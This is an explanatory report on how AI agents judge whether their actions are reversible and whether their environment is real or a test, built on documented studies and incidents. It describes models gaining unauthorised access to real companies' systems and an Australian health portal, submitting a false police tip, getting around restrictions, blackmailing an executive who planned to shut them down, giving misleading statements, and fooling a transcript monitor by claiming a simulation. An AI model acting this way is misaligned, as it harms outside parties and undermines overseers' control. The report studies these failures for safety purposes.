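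Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but the rules are narrow because the other party may already have relied on the trade. Under the American rules that applied to Knight's trades, a mistake in a single stock priced between $25 and $50 generally qualified if the trade was at least 5% away from a reference price, usually the last sale. If an event affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%. Someone who paid $43 for a stock with a reference price of $40 was 7.5% above it, and could have had the trade cancelled if the error was isolated, but not if the same fault had affected 19 other stocks. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks.

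A trade's class can depend on its size. An order for three ounces of silver is compensable, since the buyer can sell the silver back at once for a small and fairly predictable loss. An order for three million ounces differs only in the quantity, but selling that much back would push the price down, and nobody could know the cost in advance. The larger order therefore fails the R2 requirement of a limited, knowable cost.

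### Broken objects and injuries

A robot that puts a silver bar on the wrong tray can pick it up again. If it drops a vase, someone can buy another, but that compensates the owner only if the vase was replaceable. Even similar movements can differ in whether they can be undone. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent could push a box to the right and later push it back, or take a shorter route by pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently.

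Injuries are often harder to undo, because no one can restore the body on command. At a tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a chess-playing robot gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it after he reached for the board sooner than the operators expected. A broken finger usually heals, but it takes weeks.

Restoring a checkpoint can't undo physical harm, so developers have to prevent it. They can limit a robot's speed and force, keep people out of its reach, or have it stop when something unexpected enters its path. Berman and colleagues' staff could stop their robot when it headed for a glass door, but a stop button helps only if someone can press it before the harm happens.

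### The same command in another setting

Closing a browser tab can't be classed as always reversible or always irreversible, because whether a draft survives depends on the browser setup, the type of text field and whether the page saves the text. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms in three browsers, then closed and reopened the tabs. An unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in full in their Chromium and Firefox setups but was lost in their Safari setup. A draft in a rich-text editor, the kind with buttons for bold and italics, was lost in all three. If the page had been saving the text locally after every keystroke, the draft came back in every browser. The browsers also differed in version and in how the researchers controlled them, so the results don't show that one is safer than another.

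Developers can make an agent's actions safer by changing the systems it works in. If outgoing emails are held for a minute, the agent can cancel them during that minute. Replit now gives each published application its own database, so a deletion during development no longer affects customers. Changes to a system can also make actions harder to undo, even if nobody edits the agent. A private file can be restored from a copy, but once somebody sets its folder to publish automatically, people may read a mistaken edit before the agent's next step. The tool, the command and the confirmation can look identical in both cases, so a model that doesn't know which setting it is in can't reliably judge whether it will be able to undo an action.

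## How a model can tell real consequences from simulated ones

Suppose a model asks a tool to transfer $500 and gets back "Transfer complete". It receives the same tokens whether a bank moved the money or a simulator returned a canned reply. The model can judge which happened only from the rest of its prompt and what it learned in training.

Training can make models worse at telling real environments from simulated ones, because they mostly learn to act in simulators. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 training tasks are simulated, and a model then sees evidence 20 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. If it starts from the training odds, it will still be about 98% sure that the environment is simulated. If half of the environments it meets after release are real, it should instead be about 95% sure that this one is real. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic suspects a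 similar effect in its own models. In a September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, it suggested that they may lean towards "simulation" whenever they are uncertain.

### Clues that can mislead

A model usually has some clues about whether it is dealing with a real system or a simulator, because most simulators don't give every reply with the same probability as the real system. If one did, no observation could change the odds that the system was real.

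The most direct clue is the prompt, which can be wrong. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Dates can mislead a model too. If its training text ends in 2025, that text contains few genuine documents dated 2026, so the correct date may look fictional. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 and website security certificates from unfamiliar issuers as signs of simulation. Names that look made up can also appear in real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 found an account called "ctf@example.com" in a real company's records, where another AI system had probably left it. "CTF" stands for capture the flag, a security exercise in which participants retrieve hidden data from a practice system.

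An unreleased Anthropic research model inferred that a reply had not crossed the real internet because it came back too fast, in 0.155 seconds. The suspicion was reasonable, but a nearby server can also answer quickly.

Other parties' reactions are weaker evidence of real consequences than they seem, because an elaborate enough simulation could include them. A model that assumes it is in such a simulation can explain away almost anything it sees. For example, when real companies' security software responded to something Mythos 5 had done, the model mistook the companies for scripted characters.

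A model could ask for something a simulator is unlikely to have, such as this morning's news. A correct answer shows only that the channel it came through is real. In the first phase of Project Vend, for example, the agent running the office shop had real customers and a real web search tool, but its email tool couldn't send real emails.

### Acting while in doubt

A model doesn't have to settle the question before choosing what to do. Let $p$ be the probability that it is in a test, $G$ the value of completing the action if so, and $H$ the harm if the environment is real. If stopping is worth nothing either way, the model should go ahead only if

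$$pG>(1-p)H,\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{H}{G}$$

Suppose the next step is to delete a customer database, and the model is 90% sure that the database is a fake. Finishing the test would give the developer information worth $50, while deleting a real database would cost $10,000. The expected value of deleting it is

$$0.9\times50-0.1\times10{,}000=-955$$

dollars, so the model should act as if the database were real. To justify the deletion, the odds of a test would have to be better than 200 to 1, or about 99.5%. The model has odds of 9 to 1. It would need further evidence at least 22 times as likely in a test as in reality, and an odd date or a fast reply is nowhere near that strong. If it can get a reliable answer from the developer for $5, asking is worth $0.9\times50-5=40$ dollars, which beats both deleting and stopping.

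This rule still allows a model to take low-risk actions, such as reading a sample file, which does little harm even if the file is real. Caution also does no harm when a test is meant to show what the model would do with a real database, because stopping is the right answer whether or not the database is real. It becomes a problem in a security exercise, where the developer wants the model to attack the practice system. The model then needs information about which systems it has permission to attack, because an estimated 90% chance that everything is fake doesn't give it permission.

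### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models estimate the probability that each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test rather than real use. The score was the chance that a model would give a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

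A good score here means that a model ranks cases well. The database example requires a model that is right 90% of the time when it says it is "90% sure", and a good score doesn't guarantee that.

Models' ability to recognise tests soon became a practical problem for developers. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. In 2026, according to the Indian brokerage Upstox, Anthropic found that suspecting a test had a moderate effect on Claude Opus 4.6 and generally made it more compliant. Anthropic thought this wasn't hiding important problems, partly because it also had evidence from pilot use.

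The newest figures measure the reverse skill of recognising that something is real. Anthropic cut off the records of its incidents just before the harmful steps and asked nine models whether the systems involved were real. For the two incidents in which the original model had mentioned a simulation, Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% and 79% of its answers. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so in 0 to 22% of theirs. However, Mythos 5.1 was judging another model's actions and might be less candid about its own.

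### Saying it is real and acting on it

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test.

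The two percentages don't show whether the model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, or what would happen if somebody made it believe that the situation was real. Anthropic didn't choose which runs would produce which statement, and a run in which the model reasoned carefully might have been more likely both to notice that the story was artificial and to reject blackmail. Careful reasoning would then be a confounder, like air pressure in the barometer example.

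The statement might also be an inaccurate report of what the model's internal states represent. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, which is encouraging, although a newer model might have read about such a famous scenario.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

The four incidents in Anthropic's assessment happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by one outside partner. In each run, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to people outside the exercise during about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

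| Model | What it appeared to believe | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | The session timed out during a further attempt |
| Internal research model | The same, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped its attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
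| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30, 2026. That search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January but became known only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

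In July, Anthropic wrote that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have based such strong claims on the models' statements. The experiments it ran between those months are the best evidence so far on whether a model's stated beliefs drive its behaviour.

The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the replies that the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described its environment as real in about 1% of its actions. It evidently could recognize the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

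The researchers then replayed the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan, changing the evidence it saw. With stronger signs of reality, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Unlike the blackmail comparison, this was an intervention, and the results suggest that what Mythos 5 said about reality had little effect on what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

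Other results also give reason to doubt the model's statements. It admitted that real harm was possible in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as private. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words suggested unspoken doubts in some places, but Anthropic calls that evidence weak because their output can be made up.

The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. It always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when they began it with a statement that the situation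 was a simulation. The stated conclusion therefore does seem to affect what this model does, at least when the researchers wrote it.

When asked at various points, Opus 4.7 said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. Adding proof that the company was an established business hardly changed its behaviour. It made some contact with the company's system in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the proof. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and nearly all of that contact was reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model almost never asked whether it had permission, although that was the information it needed.

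These incidents seem to contradict the blackmail study, in which the model behaved worse when it said that the situation was real. In the incidents, and in Anthropic's later simulations of them, models excused their behavior by saying that the situation was simulated. The simplest explanation is that being in a test has different implications in the two settings. In the blackmail scenario, it implies that somebody is judging the model's ethics, while in a hacking exercise it implies that attacking is the assignment and that no one will get hurt. Researchers who record only whether a model mentions a test would miss this difference.

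A test can also have real consequences when its internet access is deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers such tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

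### A false tip and a health portal

Models have also acted on real systems during much more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around restrictions on data and tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the four security incidents.

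In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the page's form to say that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

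It is unclear what the model took the page to be. The phrase "example tasks" may have led it to treat a real form as practice. It would then have misjudged the task's consequences, even if it knew the website was genuine. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to a different cause, which it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

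Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic changed its training to make this behaviour less likely and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

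OpenAI had a similar delay in a more serious case. On June 18, 2026, one of its research models entered a restricted part of an Australian Medicare statistics portal during what Health Tech World describes as a health research task (*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The Australian government said the model had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The company notified the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days after the access. That period includes the time OpenAI took to notice the access and then to tell anyone.

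It is also unclear whether this model treated the portal as real. A health research task contains little to suggest that a government portal is fake, so the problem may have been about permission, as with Opus 4.7, rather than about telling real systems from simulated ones. The most visible change so far has been political. Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI's response, and by November the government was planning stricter rules for AI.

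### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat something imaginary as real. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how this happened to Claudius, the Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent that ran the office shop at a loss.

On March 31, 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius became hostile and threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract in person. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

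Claudius then noticed that it was April 1. Its notes recorded a meeting, also imaginary, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. This invented explanation cleared up the confusion that earlier invented events had caused, and Claudius returned to normal.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. It mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack. The way an agent stores its history may also have contributed. If a model writes a false memory into its notes, it later reads that memory back as input, with nothing to distinguish it from a record of a real event. A harness could help by keeping tool results separate from the model's notes, so that the model could check whether any message from Sarah had arrived.

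### Labels, isolation and training

A developer could tell the model which systems are real. The experiment with Mythos 5 suggests that a clear label works if it is true and appears near the end of the prompt. When the researchers reminded the model which systems the exercise covered, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last in the prompt, and in 40% if three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. A label on each tool result would therefore probably work better than a sentence at the start, and a harness that generated the label from the actual network settings would avoid the mistake in the four prompts.

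Labeling simulations has drawbacks. Someone who wanted a model to do harm could forge a label to pass off a real task as a simulation. Labels would also spoil tests of how a model behaves when the stakes appear real.

Isolating a model from the internet works whether or not the model believes it is in a simulation, but it is no use for an agent whose job is to send real orders. Anthropic thinks the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. For cases where isolation fails, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to leave its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor has to look at what the model does rather than rely on its reasoning. When Anthropic tested a new monitor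 that checks transcripts afterwards, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

An easier measure is to give the model a way to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own practice target and tried eight times to end the task, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic gave the research model an explicit option to quit, it quit within four turns of losing its target in every replay. Coding agents also cheated less when they could stop and ask for help.

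Developers can also train models to be careful when they are unsure. Anthropic has built training tasks that have a legitimate obstacle and reward the model only for accepting that it can't finish. Its researchers scored models from 1 to 10 on how much they distorted evidence to suit the task, where 1 is best. A version of Mythos 5 from midway through training averaged about 5.2. Further training with more of these tasks lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. The company had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

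The newer models still have the problem to some extent. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, the two newer models. Those two did so only after saying that the environment was simulated. They were right, so these runs can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one. But neither reliably followed the rule from the database example, that a model should hold back even when it is probably in a test.
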